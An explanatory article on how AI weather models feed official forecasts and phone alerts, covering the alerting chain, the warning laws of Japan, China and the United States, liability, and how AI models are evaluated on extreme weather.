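# Human oversight of AI weather forecasts in emergencies: official warnings, forecasters and weather apps

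## From weather model to phone alert

Human oversight of AI weather forecasts means that people check and interpret a model's prediction of dangerous weather before the public responds to it. It became a practical matter in 2025 and 2026, when weather agencies in Europe and the United States began running AI models every day alongside their older ones. Phones complicate this oversight because the same screen can show a public agency's warning just above a prediction that no forecaster has looked at.

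A forecast reaches a phone through a fairly fixed chain of steps. Satellites, weather balloons, buoys, aircraft and radar measure the atmosphere. Computer models use these measurements to project the weather forward, usually many times with small variations. A forecaster compares the results and writes an official forecast. If the forecast includes dangerous weather, a public body with the legal power to do so issues a watch or a warning, and software turns that notice into an alert for phones, radios and televisions.

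Hurricane Isaias, which struck near Destin, Florida, as a Category 2 storm in early October 2026, shows why the step between weather model and phone alert matters. According to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), conventional models at first took the storm toward southeastern Louisiana, while an AI model from Google DeepMind pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. But the DeepMind model predicted the storm's strength less accurately than the blend of models at the National Hurricane Center (NHC), the US office that forecasts tropical storms. At the NHC, a person still decides what to tell the public based on forecasts like these.

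### Two ways to compute the weather

Physics-based and AI weather models both start from an estimate of the atmosphere's current pressure, wind, temperature and humidity at every point on a grid. Measurements leave large gaps, especially over the oceans, so agencies fill them by adjusting a recent short-range forecast toward the latest observations. Meteorologists call this process data assimilation and the resulting estimate the initial conditions.

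A physics-based model needs a supercomputer to solve equations for how air moves, heats, cools and carries moisture, one short time step after another. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett explains that developers train an AI model on a "reanalysis", a global reconstruction of several decades of weather. The model then estimates future weather from relationships between variables in that record, without solving the equations.

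The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which works for 35 nations, has its own AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes how the centre trained it. The model received the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and predicted the state six hours later. In 260,000 rounds of training on weather from 1979 to 2022, the centre adjusted the model's internal numbers to reduce the squared error of that prediction. It then trained the model on chains of its own predictions, up to three days long. The finished model forecasts ten days in forty six-hour steps, using its earlier predictions as input for later ones. This takes about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor.

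The equations in a physics-based model keep its forecasts within certain physical limits, but a learned model has no such limits unless somebody builds them in. An earlier version of AIFS often forecast negative rainfall. Moldovan and colleagues fixed this by adding a final layer that turns negative values into zero, and the rain forecasts also improved. Explaining an AI model's forecasts is a harder problem. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist in Miami, told Meszaros that forecasters do not know why an AI model gets a forecast right or wrong.

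AI models still depend on physics-based modelling. The reanalysis they learn from was produced by scientists who fitted a physics-based model to old observations. When ECMWF (2025) launched its set of AI forecasts, it noted that they still take their initial conditions from physics-based data assimilation.

### Ensembles, and why AI makes them cheap

Small errors in the initial conditions grow with time, and a single forecast doesn't show how far off it may be. Agencies therefore run an ensemble of many forecasts for the same period, each slightly varied. If a storm comes ashore in Florida in 45 of 50 runs and in Louisiana in the other five, the ensemble suggests that landfall in Florida is more likely but Louisiana is still possible.

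The number of runs also matters. During the January 2026 winter storm, the climate scientist Carl Schreck explained in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As massive winter storm hits, NWS has been using new AI-powered forecasts* (2026) that a 75% chance of sleet is more reliable when it comes from 300 runs out of 400 than from 30 out of 40. If the runs were independent, the standard error of that 75% would be √(0.75 × 0.25 / n), or about 7 percentage points for 40 runs and about 2 for 400.

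Physics-based ensembles stay small because each forecast in them requires its own supercomputer run. ECMWF reported that its AI ensemble of 51 forecasts runs over ten times faster than its physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), parent of the US National Weather Service, reported that its 31-member AI ensemble uses 9% of the computing of its physics-based ensemble, and that its single AI forecast uses 0.3% of its physics-based counterpart's (WeatherNation, *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, 2025). According to TechSpot, NOAA's savings exclude the energy used for training. Hogsett expects that hurricane forecasters may soon have thousands of possible outcomes to draw on.

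More members help only if they differ in the right ways. The formula above assumes that members are independent, and averaging cannot remove an error they all share. NOAA's 31 AI members have a lot in common because they all come from one model, Google DeepMind's GraphCast. In Project EAGLE, the programme behind the ensemble, NOAA trained GraphCast further on its own recent analyses and saved several versions along the way to make up the 31. The agency says it is still working on the range of outcomes they produce. It also runs a 62-member hybrid ensemble that combines the 31 AI members with the 31 physics-based ones. In NOAA's tests, the hybrid did better than either ensemble alone on most measures. Hogsett's account suggests this is because the two methods make different types of error, so each can expose some of the other's.

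### Which agencies run AI models

ECMWF was first, introducing a single AIFS forecast in February 2025 and the ensemble that July. It released the second version of both on 12 May 2026, the same day it upgraded its physics-based system (ECMWF, 2026). The ensemble now runs four times a day and forecasts up to 15 days ahead (ECMWF, *AIFS ENS v2*, 2026). NOAA put its three AI systems into operation in December 2025. Germany's weather service followed on 2 March 2026 with a model that works on a 13 km grid in three-hour steps (Göcke, Jacob and colleagues, *AICON*, 2026). The NHC also has the DeepMind hurricane model, which it tested during the 2025 season and began using as guidance before the season ended.

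All of these agencies still use physics-based models. On 3 November 2026 NOAA (2026) introduced a new physics-based regional model, the Rapid Refresh Forecast System. It updates every hour on a 3 km grid, fine enough to predict thunderstorms and flash floods. ECMWF's AI ensemble started out on a 31 km grid, compared with 9 km for its physics-based ensemble.

### Forecast, watch, warning, alert

Forecasters treat all of this output as guidance to consult before writing the official forecast. According to the National Weather Service's *Hurricane and Tropical Storm Watches, Warnings, Advisories and Outlooks*, the NHC publishes a new advisory at least every six hours while a storm is active, and every three hours once coastal watches or warnings are in effect. A model's forecast can change sharply from one run to the next. Michael Brennan, the NHC's director, told Meszaros that continuity is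 a large part of what the human forecaster adds.

A forecast is any statement of what the weather is expected to do, whoever makes it. Watches and warnings are official notices about a hazard, and they differ in how confident forecasters are. According to the National Ocean Service's *What is the difference between a hurricane watch and a warning?*, a hurricane watch means that sustained winds of 74 mph or more are possible in an area, and a hurricane warning means that forecasters expect them. An alert is the message that carries the notice to a device, so one warning can produce alerts on a million phones.

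The National Hurricane Center times hurricane watches and warnings to the expected arrival of tropical-storm-force winds, which start at 39 mph, because preparing becomes difficult once they begin. It issues a watch about 48 hours before it expects those winds and a warning about 36 hours before (National Hurricane Center, 2026). If the winds are due in a town at 8 p.m. on Friday, the watch should go out around 8 p.m. on Wednesday and the warning around 8 a.m. on Thursday.

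Forecasts at that range are still quite uncertain. In the same update, two-thirds of the centre's recent Atlantic track errors fall within 62 nautical miles for forecasts 48 hours ahead and within 49 for forecasts 36 hours ahead. A watch therefore has to cover a long stretch of coast, some of which will escape the worst of the storm. Countries also choose different lead times. The Government of Canada's *Tropical storm and hurricane watches* uses 36 hours for a watch. Some hazards allow far less time. The US extreme wind warning, for the most violent part of a major hurricane, comes when the winds are due within an hour.

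### How a warning gets to a phone

Radios, televisions, sirens and phones all use different technical formats, and an official with a storm approaching has no time to write the same warning for each. The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) provides a single digital message that every system can read. The message is like a form, and *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), from the international standards body OASIS, defines each field. The first part identifies the message and its source, and links it to any earlier message that it updates or cancels. Another part describes the event's urgency (how much time remains to prepare), severity and certainty, and gives instructions for the public. The sender can repeat this part in other languages. The sender specifies the area as a shape in latitude and longitude, a code or a description in words.

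Some fields in a CAP alert accept only set values. In *CAP Alert Elements*, a list from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), "Likely" means a probability of 50% or more and "Possible" means less than 50%. Distinguishing a warning from an alert is useful because a phone can fail to receive the alert while the warning remains in force, although the CAP standard treats the two words as synonyms.

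In the United States, the message goes to the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) operates. More than 1,800 federal, state, local, tribal and territorial authorities use it, according to FEMA's *Integrated Public Alert & Warning System*. An official writes the message in CAP-compatible software. IPAWS authenticates it and sends it simultaneously to broadcasters, weather radio, mobile networks and internet services. Security matters here because a forged message would travel as fast as a real one. In June 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the broadcasters and carriers, approved rules that add an authentication ID for checking alerts before they go out, according to SC Media's *FCC approves new cybersecurity rules for emergency alerts and undersea cables* (2026).

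A Wireless Emergency Alert is the loud message that interrupts whatever a phone is doing. It travels by cell broadcast, in which a cell tower sends one signal to every phone in range instead of a separate text to each number. Congestion does not delay it, even when calls and data are failing, as FEMA explained in *What is the Commercial Mobile Alert System (CMAS)* when the service was new. The phone doesn't need a weather app to receive it.

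Weather apps deliver the same warning differently. An app's servers read a feed of official alerts over the internet, compare the area in each alert with users' locations, and send a notification to the phones inside it. OASIS described something similar in 2010, noting that a location-aware device could itself check whether a message applied to its owner. App alerts are more fragile than cell broadcast because they depend on a data connection, on the user having shared a location, and on how often the company checks the feed.

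### Two streams on one screen

Apps usually show the relayed warning in a banner at the top, above the hourly temperatures, rain and wind for the user's location, which may come from a different source. If a hurricane watch covers a coastal town but the latest run of the app's model takes the storm eighty miles further west, the screen shows the watch above a forecast of showers and a 25 mph breeze. This can happen when the app is working properly, because the watch reflects the judgement of forecasters who compared many models, while the app's hourly forecast may rely on only one.

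Apps differ in how much human work goes into the hourly figures below the banner. Some display the agency's forecast, so the figures and the banner come from the same forecasters. Others belong to companies that blend several models, often with their own observations, and employ meteorologists to monitor and correct the result.

The remaining kind of app interpolates raw model output. A model produces values only at its grid points, so the app estimates the value at the user's address as a weighted average of the surrounding points. On a 31 km grid, a town halfway between a point at sea with 70 mph winds and one inland with 40 mph winds would get 55 mph. The average can never exceed the highest value that went into it, so if the model has smoothed away a narrow band of violent wind, interpolation will not restore it, however precise the address on the screen. This is one of several reasons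 such apps can go wrong in storms.

### In the loop and over the loop

A person is "in the loop" when they approve each output before it goes further, and "over the loop" when the system publishes by itself while they supervise and step in if something looks wrong.

The NHC works in the first way, where no model's track becomes the official forecast until a forecaster decides it should. Hogsett uses nearly the same phrase, "experts in the loop", and answers "no" when asked whether AI will replace them. A company whose meteorologists monitor an automatic blend has people over the loop. An app that interpolates raw output may have no one in or over the loop, at least for the number a given user sees.

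The label fits a single step better than a whole service. After a forecaster approves a hurricane warning, software authenticates, routes and displays it, normally without further approval. Earlier steps can also run without a person. The CAP standard's use scenarios include one in which an autonomous sensor system originates an alert.

Approving each forecast takes time and staff. A centre with a handful of active storms and a six-hour cycle can manage this, but an app that refreshes its forecast for millions of addresses every hour cannot have a meteorologist sign off each figure. Its staff can at most supervise the forecasts, which helps only if the person on shift spots a bad one before somebody in the storm's path has relied on it.

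## Deciding who may issue a warning

Whether a person must check a storm forecast before the public sees it is partly a legal question. That question mattered less when few organisations besides governments could afford to run a global weather model. Now anyone can download several of the leading AI models and run them on a single graphics processor. When Typhoon Bavi approached eastern China in July 2026, bloggers posted their own forecasts using such models, and some charged for predictions for specific places, according to Peng (2026), in *Chinese bloggers warned AI storm forecasts may be illegal*. One blogger in Shandong gave a "90 per cent chance" that the storm could move deep into the province. China's state broadcaster warned that such posts might break the law.

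Countries differ on who may issue weather forecasts and warnings. China restricts who may publish forecasts. Japan licenses private forecasters but allows only the state to issue warnings. The United States lets anyone issue either, as long as they don't pose as the official source.

### Japan: licensed forecasters, official warnings

Japan's rules are in the *Meteorological Service Act* (1952), published in English by Japanese Law Translation and last amended in 2025. The Act defines a warning as a forecast made "to warn that a serious disaster may occur". A statement's purpose therefore makes it a warning, whatever the sender calls it. Under Article 23, only the Japan Meteorological Agency may issue warnings, apart from exceptions that the cabinet sets by order.

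Anyone else who wants to run a forecasting service needs a licence from the agency. Applicants must show that they have the staff and equipment to collect and analyse weather data, and that they can receive the agency's warnings quickly. Once licensed, they must "make efforts" to pass those warnings on to their users.

The Act also requires a company to employ a certified forecaster, who has passed a state examination, at every office where it predicts the weather, and to assign the prediction to that forecaster. A company that lets anyone else do it risks a fine of up to 500,000 yen. The article makes no exception for companies whose forecasts come from an AI model. It doesn't specify how closely the forecaster must examine an automated forecast, so either approving each one or supervising a stream of them might satisfy it.

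For floods, landslides and storm surges, the company's calculation method must also meet a technical standard. The company may give these forecasts only to customers who have first been told what to watch for when using them, and it must keep the forecasts from reaching anyone else. This makes it hard to offer private flood forecasts in an app that anyone can open.

Japan tightened this system in 2026. According to Weathernews (2026), the agency was responding to false emergency warnings and forecasts with no scientific basis that had spread online. Weathernews is a forecasting company that stands to gain when the agency keeps unlicensed rivals out. The agency can now publish the names of violators. JWA, another Japanese forecasting provider, dates the stronger rules to 29 May 2026 and says a company needs the licence if it forecasts Japan's weather for users in Japan. A foreign company must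 also name a representative or agent in Japan, which gives the agency somebody to contact about an app run from abroad.

### China: official forecasts and rules for AI

China goes further and restricts forecasts as well as warnings. Article 22 of the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Meteorology Law* (中华人民共和国气象法, 2016) gives official weather stations the sole right to issue either to the public. Stations run by other government departments may issue specialised forecasts only for use within their own systems. A blogger's forecast of a typhoon's track can therefore be illegal even if it is accurate and calmly worded. Broadcasters, newspapers and telecom companies must use current information from an official station and state its name and the time of issue. Violators face an order to correct the breach, a formal warning and a possible fine of up to 50,000 yuan.

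In April 2025 China added rules specifically for AI, which took effect that June. The China Meteorological Administration's *Measures for AI Meteorological Application Services of China promulgated* (2025) called them the first legal standard of their kind among WMO members. Pan Jinjun, an official at the same agency, explained the requirements at a WMO conference that September. According to Pan (2025), in *AI + Meteorology*, an organisation that provides weather information must register with the provincial weather authority and obtain its data through legal channels, labelled with its source and limits on use. The organisation must also file its algorithm with the authorities, complete a security assessment and label any AI-generated product.

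Under Article 22, a registered company with an approved algorithm must still pass on the official stations' public forecasts and warnings instead of issuing its own. The measures are meant to be stricter for high-risk uses such as disaster forecasting than for uses such as tourism apps. They also cover reviewing information before release and handling complaints, according to Akin's *China's Measures for Artificial Intelligence Meteorological Application Services* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration adopted order No. 45* (2025) reports that the weather authority supervises AI forecasting nationally and the cyberspace authority has an administrative role.

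More than 70% of the Chinese public got weather information from apps in 2023, according to a Chinese technical specification for rating weather apps (新媒体（APP）气象服务质量评价技术规范). "Content consistency" in the three-day forecast makes up 14% of an app's quantitative score, and the app earns further points for how well it passes on warnings. This scoring discourages apps from showing contradictory information, but it also gives them little reason to publish a forecast that differs from everyone else's, even when that forecast is better.

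### The United States: open forecasting beside an official source

US law makes the federal government responsible for issuing storm warnings but does not bar others from issuing their own. Section 313 of Title 15 of the US Code puts the Secretary of Commerce in charge of "the forecasting of weather, the issue of storm warnings" and related tasks, which the National Weather Service carries out. No federal law requires private forecasters to hold a licence, and a law that did would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. AccuWeather sells its own storm warnings to businesses. The Weather Channel has named winter storms since 2012, although the National Weather Service does not use the names.

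A private forecaster may not impersonate the government. Under section 2074 of Title 18, anyone who knowingly publishes a counterfeit forecast or warning as an official one can be fined or imprisoned for up to ninety days. The statute's wording is old and refers to the Weather Bureau and the Signal Service. Only approved public authorities can send messages through IPAWS, the federal alert system. The law also protects the emergency alert tones, and in 2019 ABC agreed to pay $395,000 after a late-night comedy show used a simulation of them.

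Suppose a company's AI model predicts gusts of 80 mph in a town tomorrow evening, and the national agency has issued no warning. In the United States, the company can publish the figure and urge people to stay indoors. In Japan, a licensed company whose certified forecaster has approved the prediction can publish the wind speed, but can't present it as a disaster warning. In China, the company can't publish the forecast.

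### The case for a single official voice

The WMO has long described national weather services as the single authoritative voice for weather warnings in their countries. Pan's talk applies this "single-voice principle" to AI, though it gives a Chinese official's view, not a WMO position. Pan accepts that private companies can fill gaps in weather services, but warns of "fragmented or exaggerated messaging or unaccountable decision-making" once anyone can easily obtain AI predictions.

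The most obvious problem with letting several sources issue warnings is that their instructions can conflict. If one app tells a family to leave and another tells their neighbours to stay, at least one household has bad advice, and both may lose time working out which to follow. Even good advice can do harm if it arrives at the wrong time. Emergency managers often evacuate the most exposed zones first so that the roads don't jam, and a private message telling the whole city to leave at once would undo that plan.

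A private app also cannot easily reproduce the link between an official warning and the people who respond to it. When the Japan Meteorological Agency issues a warning, the Act requires it to notify bodies including the police, the fire agency, the coast guard, the prefectures, the regional telephone companies and the public broadcaster, NHK. NHK must broadcast the warning immediately. Other recipients pass it to the mayors, who tell residents. Mayors must take steps to inform the public of "emergency warnings", which signal a likely catastrophe, but need only try to do so for ordinary warnings. Before the agency sets the thresholds for emergency warnings, it must consult prefectural governors, who must consult the mayors. If an app sends its own warning, none of this happens, and people who act on it may arrive at a shelter that hasn't opened.

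An official source can also be held accountable for its mistakes under rules that don't apply to a blogger who predicts the same storm. Under Article 40 of China's Meteorology Law, weather officials whose negligence leads to a serious missed or mistaken warning face disciplinary action, and prosecution if the losses are grave enough to make it a crime.

These arguments are about warnings. They are a much weaker case against private forecasting, where the WMO itself wants more cooperation. In July 2025 the WMO (2025) asked its members to comment on a draft call for governments, companies and other parties to develop AI forecasting together, and it was also consulting companies that build the models.

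### The case for several sources

A second source of warnings can catch storms that the first one misses. If three sources each miss one dangerous storm in five, and their errors are unrelated, all three will miss the same storm only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if each also gives a false warning on 2% of quiet days, someone who follows all three will get at least one false warning on about 6% of quiet days (1 − 0.98³), roughly three times as often as from a single source. The benefit shrinks if the sources tend to miss the same storms, which is likely when several apps run the same AI model from the same initial conditions.

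Watch Duty, a nonprofit wildfire app that John Mills founded in California in 2021, is a second source that sometimes provides information before the authorities have published anything. Its staff and volunteers, many of them former firefighters and dispatchers, listen to emergency radio, watch camera feeds and post what they can confirm. During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, it became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

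Watch Duty is a weaker precedent for AI forecasts than it may seem, because people vet its posts, which mostly describe fires that are already burning. The evacuation orders in the app come from public authorities, so if a county is late to order an evacuation, the app has no order to show. The app mainly gives the public faster, clearer access to information from the emergency services.

Google's earthquake alerts are closer to an automated warning. Android phones detect shaking with their motion sensors, and Google's servers combine the signals to estimate the earthquake's size and alert phones further away before the shaking arrives. The stronger alert, "Take Action", takes over the screen and sounds a loud alarm, while the weaker one, "Be Aware", resembles an ordinary notification. When a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck Turkey at 4:17 a.m. on 6 February 2023, the country had no nationwide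 service sending such alerts to phones, a gap that a private system could fill.

Google's earthquake alert system largely failed to give people an adequate warning. It estimated the magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9 and sent only 469 Take Action alerts, its strongest kind. About half a million people got the weaker notification, which was unlikely to wake them. Google's researchers later reran the event with an improved algorithm, which would have sent the strongest alert to 10 million people, some of whom could have had up to 35 seconds to take cover. They published these results in the journal *Science* in July 2025, more than two years after the earthquake. A public agency might have made the same technical error, but it would have found it harder to leave the public without an explanation for that long.

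Coverage is the strongest argument in Africa. The continent has 37 weather radars for 1.2 billion people, while the United States and European Union have 636 for 1.1 billion, according to *Closing Africa's Early Warning Gap* (Ndlovu, 2026). Ndlovu built a system in South Africa that runs an Nvidia AI model and delivers 15-day forecasts over WhatsApp. Serving a whole country costs $1,430 to $1,730 a month, while a single modern radar costs $2 million to $8 million.

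The price comparison makes the AI system look better than it is, because a radar and a forecast model do different jobs. A radar observes where rain is falling now. Ndlovu's model forecasts in six-hour steps on a grid with points up to 28 km apart, which is too coarse to follow a cloudburst over one valley. It also depends on NOAA, a public agency in another country, for its starting data.

Ndlovu's own example suggests that the failure came after the forecast. Before the floods of January 2026, the South African Weather Service issued a Red Level 10 warning, its highest. Evacuations from Kruger National Park still began only after the flooding had started, and hundreds of guests needed emergency rescue. A WhatsApp message might have reached some people sooner, but it could have carried the official warning as easily as a new forecast. The case for private AI forecasts is stronger in countries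 whose weather service cannot produce a usable warning.

### When the official source is wrong

On the afternoon of 9 January 2025, Los Angeles County tried to send an evacuation warning to residents near the Kenneth Fire, on the county's western edge. The warning went to almost all of the county's 10 million people. It said that it applied to their area but did not name the fire or its location, so most recipients couldn't tell from the text that it wasn't meant for them. The county sent a correction about 20 minutes later, but some phones received repeat alerts in error afterwards.

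A congressional inquiry led by Representative Robert Garcia reported in May 2025 that county staff had drawn the right area on the map. The outline never reached IPAWS, probably because of a network problem, and the county's alert software did not show the operator that it was missing. The error occurred after a person had approved the warning, in a step that nobody was checking.

The county made a worse mistake two nights earlier, when it took about nine hours after the Eaton Fire began to issue West Altadena's first evacuation order. Nearly all of the fire's deaths were there. Giving one body the sole right to order an evacuation prevents contradictory orders, but nobody else can issue the order when that body is late. Second sources can also help people check a mistaken warning. During the false alert, residents who could look at an independent fire map had a quick way to see that they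 were nowhere near the flames.

### Reserving the signal and the order

A narrower rule would let anyone publish a forecast, but only designated bodies could use official warning names and colours or tell people to evacuate. A company could then say that 80 mph gusts are likely by 9 p.m., but only an official could issue a red warning.

Some Chinese local rules, which operate within the stricter national law, show what such a reserved signal can consist of. Shenzhen's rules on warning signals (深圳市气象灾害预警信号发布规定, Shenzhen municipal government, 2021) define 14 types of signal, each with a fixed name, icon, meaning and set of protective measures. Nobody may circulate a signal that Shenzhen's weather bureau did not supply. Sichuan's rules (四川省气象灾害预警信号发布与传播规定, Sichuan provincial government, 2023) generally use four levels, from blue through yellow and orange to red. Japan's Act requires anyone who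 conveys a forecast or warning by colour, light or sound to follow the government's prescribed method.

This arrangement would keep most of the benefits of both systems. The Bavi bloggers could have posted their tracks, and other forecasters could have pointed out errors in them, while residents still had one set of instructions. Airlines and other specialised users could continue buying private forecasts under their own rules.

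The line between a forecast and a warning would be hard to enforce. An app can show a purple spiral over a user's street with the words "destructive winds in 3 hours" without using any official term. This could count as a warning under Japan's definition, which considers purpose, but a rule that protects only names and colours would allow it. Colours are also hard to reserve, because weather maps have long used red for heat and heavy rain.

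The rule on who may issue warnings does not cover a misleadingly calm forecast. An app that shows light rain during a hurricane warning has not issued a warning, but it may lead users to stay where they are. Japan's duty to pass on official warnings addresses part of this problem, though the law requires only an effort to do so. How the app should display the conflict is a separate design question.

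### Who is liable

Restricting who may issue warnings does not settle who should be liable when a forecast is wrong. Japan's Act penalises forecasting without a licence and issuing unauthorised warnings, but it does not penalise a licensed company for an inaccurate forecast. China's Article 40 covers officials at public weather stations. Three months after the country's AI measures took effect, Pan listed legal responsibility for AI-driven predictions among the matters that still needed clarifying.

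In the United States, people harmed by bad forecasts have had little success in court. After fishermen died in a storm off Massachusetts in 1980, their families sued the government because the weather service had not repaired a faulty buoy. A trial judge awarded damages, but an appeals court reversed the decision in *Brown v. United States* (1986), ruling that the law shields this kind of discretionary decision by an agency. Private forecasters have also avoided liability. In *Brandt v. The Weather Channel* (1999), a federal court in Florida dismissed a claim over a man who died at sea after relying on the channel's forecast, finding that a broadcaster owed no legal duty to viewers who relied on its forecasts.

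Those cases involved one forecaster and one forecast. An AI prediction on a phone may involve a laboratory that trained the model, a public agency that supplied the initial conditions, a company that ran the model and a developer whose app turned the result into a forecast for the user's street, and each can blame another. The app developer is the easiest to hold responsible because it chose what to show, but strict liability could lead it to warn about every storm or to stop forecasting dangerous weather. A rule that protects developers who show the official forecast would avoid this, but it would also discourage them from publishing a different forecast when the official one is wrong.

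## Testing an AI forecast model before forecasters rely on it

Weather services try to find an AI model's weaknesses before forecasters come to depend on it. The model has no equations that would show engineers how it will forecast a storm stronger than any on record, so the main way to find out is to test it on such a storm.

### From old weather to live service

Developers first test the model on past weather. They give it the state of the atmosphere on a past date, let it forecast, and compare the forecast with what happened. The test dates must fall outside the training years, or the model may reproduce weather it has already learned. ECMWF trained the 2025 version of AIFS on weather up to 2022 and tested it on 2023, according to Moldovan and colleagues.

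The agency then runs the model live beside its existing system, without depending on it. This exposes problems that don't show up in tests on old data, such as late measurements, crashes, and initial conditions that are less accurate than a reanalysis. ECMWF ran AIFS this way four times a day from October 2023 until its launch in February 2025. During the live trial, forecasters compare the new model with the others every day and note where it goes wrong.

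If the model still looks useful, forecasters start consulting it alongside other guidance. The NHC began using AI models in late June 2025. It added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, which combine several models, only in 2026. Dan Brown, the centre's operations chief, gave these dates in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

After that, the agency should review the model every season while it is in use. In August 2025, six months after launch, ECMWF had to correct a fault in AIFS's rain forecasts. The forecasts it had published during the sixteen-month trial came from earlier versions, and a long trial of one version can't rule out faults in the next. A single season also contains few storms. If there are five dangerous storms in a season, a model that detects 80% of such storms in the long run has about a one-in-three chance of detecting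 all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so one season without a miss is weak evidence that the model is reliable.

### Measuring a forecast

An error is the gap between the forecast and what happened. For a hurricane's track, it is the distance between the predicted and actual positions of the centre. Testers average the errors over many forecasts, often as a root-mean-square error. To calculate it, they square each error, average the squares and take the square root of the result. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one error of 6 °C adds as much to the total as thirty-six errors of 1 °C.

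Some storms are harder to forecast than others, so an average error means little without something to compare it with. Skill compares it with a baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

If a simple baseline misplaces storms by 200 km on average and the model misplaces them by 150 km, the model's skill is 100 × (200 − 150) / 200 = 25%. A model with an average error of 250 km would have a skill of −25%. The baseline can be the usual weather for the date or the agency's current model, and a less accurate baseline gives any new model a higher skill score.

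Many warnings concern a yes-or-no event. Suppose a model predicts each day whether gales will hit a port, and after 1,000 days the results are:

| | Gales occurred | No gales |
|---|---|---|
| **Gales forecast** | 30 hits | 20 false alarms |
| **No gales forecast** | 10 misses | 940 quiet days |

- **Probability of detection** is the share of real gales that the model forecast: 30 / (30 + 10) = 75%. The miss rate is the other 25%.
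- **False alarm ratio** is the share of gale forecasts after which no gale came: 20 / (30 + 20) = 40%.
- **Critical success index** is hits divided by hits, misses and false alarms together: 30 / (30 + 10 + 20) = 50%.

The critical success index leaves out days when no gale was forecast and none occurred, because counting them can make a poor model look accurate. This model was right on 97% of days, but a model that never forecast a gale would have been right on 96%.

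A model can detect more gales by forecasting them more often. If this one forecast gales on 100 days and caught 38 of the 40, its probability of detection would rise to 95%, but its false alarm ratio would reach 62% and its critical success index would fall to 37%. Which version is better depends on how much harm misses and false alarms do to the people being warned.

Ensembles give probabilities, which need another measure. The Brier score squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast of a gale scores 0.04 if the gale comes and 0.64 if it doesn't. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score from one threshold to the whole range of possible wind speeds or temperatures. Forecasters also check calibration, which means that the event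 should happen on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast.

### The same storms at the same times

Suppose two models, A and B, each misplace an easy storm by 60 km. On a difficult storm, A is off by 240 km and B by 200 km. If A's archive lacks the difficult storm, A's average error is 60 km and B's is 130 km, even though B was as accurate as A on the easy storm and more accurate on the difficult one.

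Forecasts are often missing for reasons related to their quality. For example, a model that fails to develop a cyclone produces no track, so the failure doesn't count against its track score. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI forecast the extremes?*, addressed this by scoring every model at the same forecast times and only where at least ten runs from each model contained the storm. That left 41 of their 53 cyclones from 2025. They also reported that the storm appeared in 79% of runs from DeepMind's WeatherNext 2, which the paper calls FGN, and 66% of runs from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

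The time of day also affects how models compare. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the AI models' lead over ECMWF's ensemble in temperature forecasts was consistently larger by day than by night. Comparing one model's afternoon forecasts with another's night forecasts would mostly measure the effect of the time of day.

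### How a good average hides a bad storm

Tropical cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations, so a model could get every one of them wrong with little effect on its worldwide average. Chalumeau and colleagues found that two AI models, DeepMind's GenCast and Nvidia's FourCastNet 3, differed by about 1% on a global score but by 3–5% around cyclones. GenCast had the better score around cyclones but underestimated peak winds by more than FourCastNet 3 did for most of the first six days, so even the local score was incomplete.

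The usual way of training an AI model contributes to this. Suppose today's evidence gives equal chances of 36 °C and 42 °C tomorrow. A model trained to minimise squared error will forecast 39 °C, because being three degrees out every time gives a lower average squared error than being exactly right half the time and six degrees out the other half. This averaging also lowers the forecast peak winds of a storm whose position is uncertain.

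Testing only on extreme days creates the opposite problem, because it favors models that forecast extremes too often. On days that reached 42 °C, a careful forecast of 39 °C is three degrees too low, while a model that forecasts 42 °C every day looks perfect. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. A fair test therefore also includes days when the extreme could have happened but didn't.

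### Record heat, cold and wind

Much of the dispute over AI and extremes began with *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026). The team took the highest and lowest values at each place between 1979 and 2017 as records, then tested how well models forecast later weather that broke them. Three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, underestimated how often records fell and by how much, and their errors grew as the margin over the old record increased. ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast, HRES, did better. Team member Sebastian Engelke concluded in a release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

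Wessel and colleagues object that this comparison is between two different kinds of forecast. The three AI models estimate an average of the possible outcomes, while HRES predicts a single possible outcome, so its peaks are not averaged out. A fairer comparison is between ensembles. They compared AI and physics-based ensembles on heat over land in 2022 and found that 39–45% of record temperatures exceeded all 50 forecasts in ECMWF's ensemble. For the AI ensemble WeatherNext 2, the figure was 9–17%.

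That figure covers only records that were broken, so a model that forecast records everywhere would also do well on it. The Brier score penalises false alarms, and WeatherNext 2 still scored 24% better on it than ECMWF's ensemble three days ahead. A simple statistical correction to ECMWF's ensemble cut its share of missed records to 9–16%, as good as the AI model, but improved its Brier score by only 14%. Many agencies already apply corrections like this, so they would gain less from switching to the AI model than the raw comparison suggests.

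*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's ensemble on record-breaking cold and wind as well as heat, over land in 2022. It used a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) that counts only the part of each forecast beyond the old record. Two days ahead, all four AI ensembles did 18–34% better than ECMWF's on heat and 34–41% better on cold. Ten days ahead, they did 2–10% better on heat and 9–17% better on cold. Three of the four also did 16–19% better on wind at the record threshold two days ahead, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, did 29% worse.

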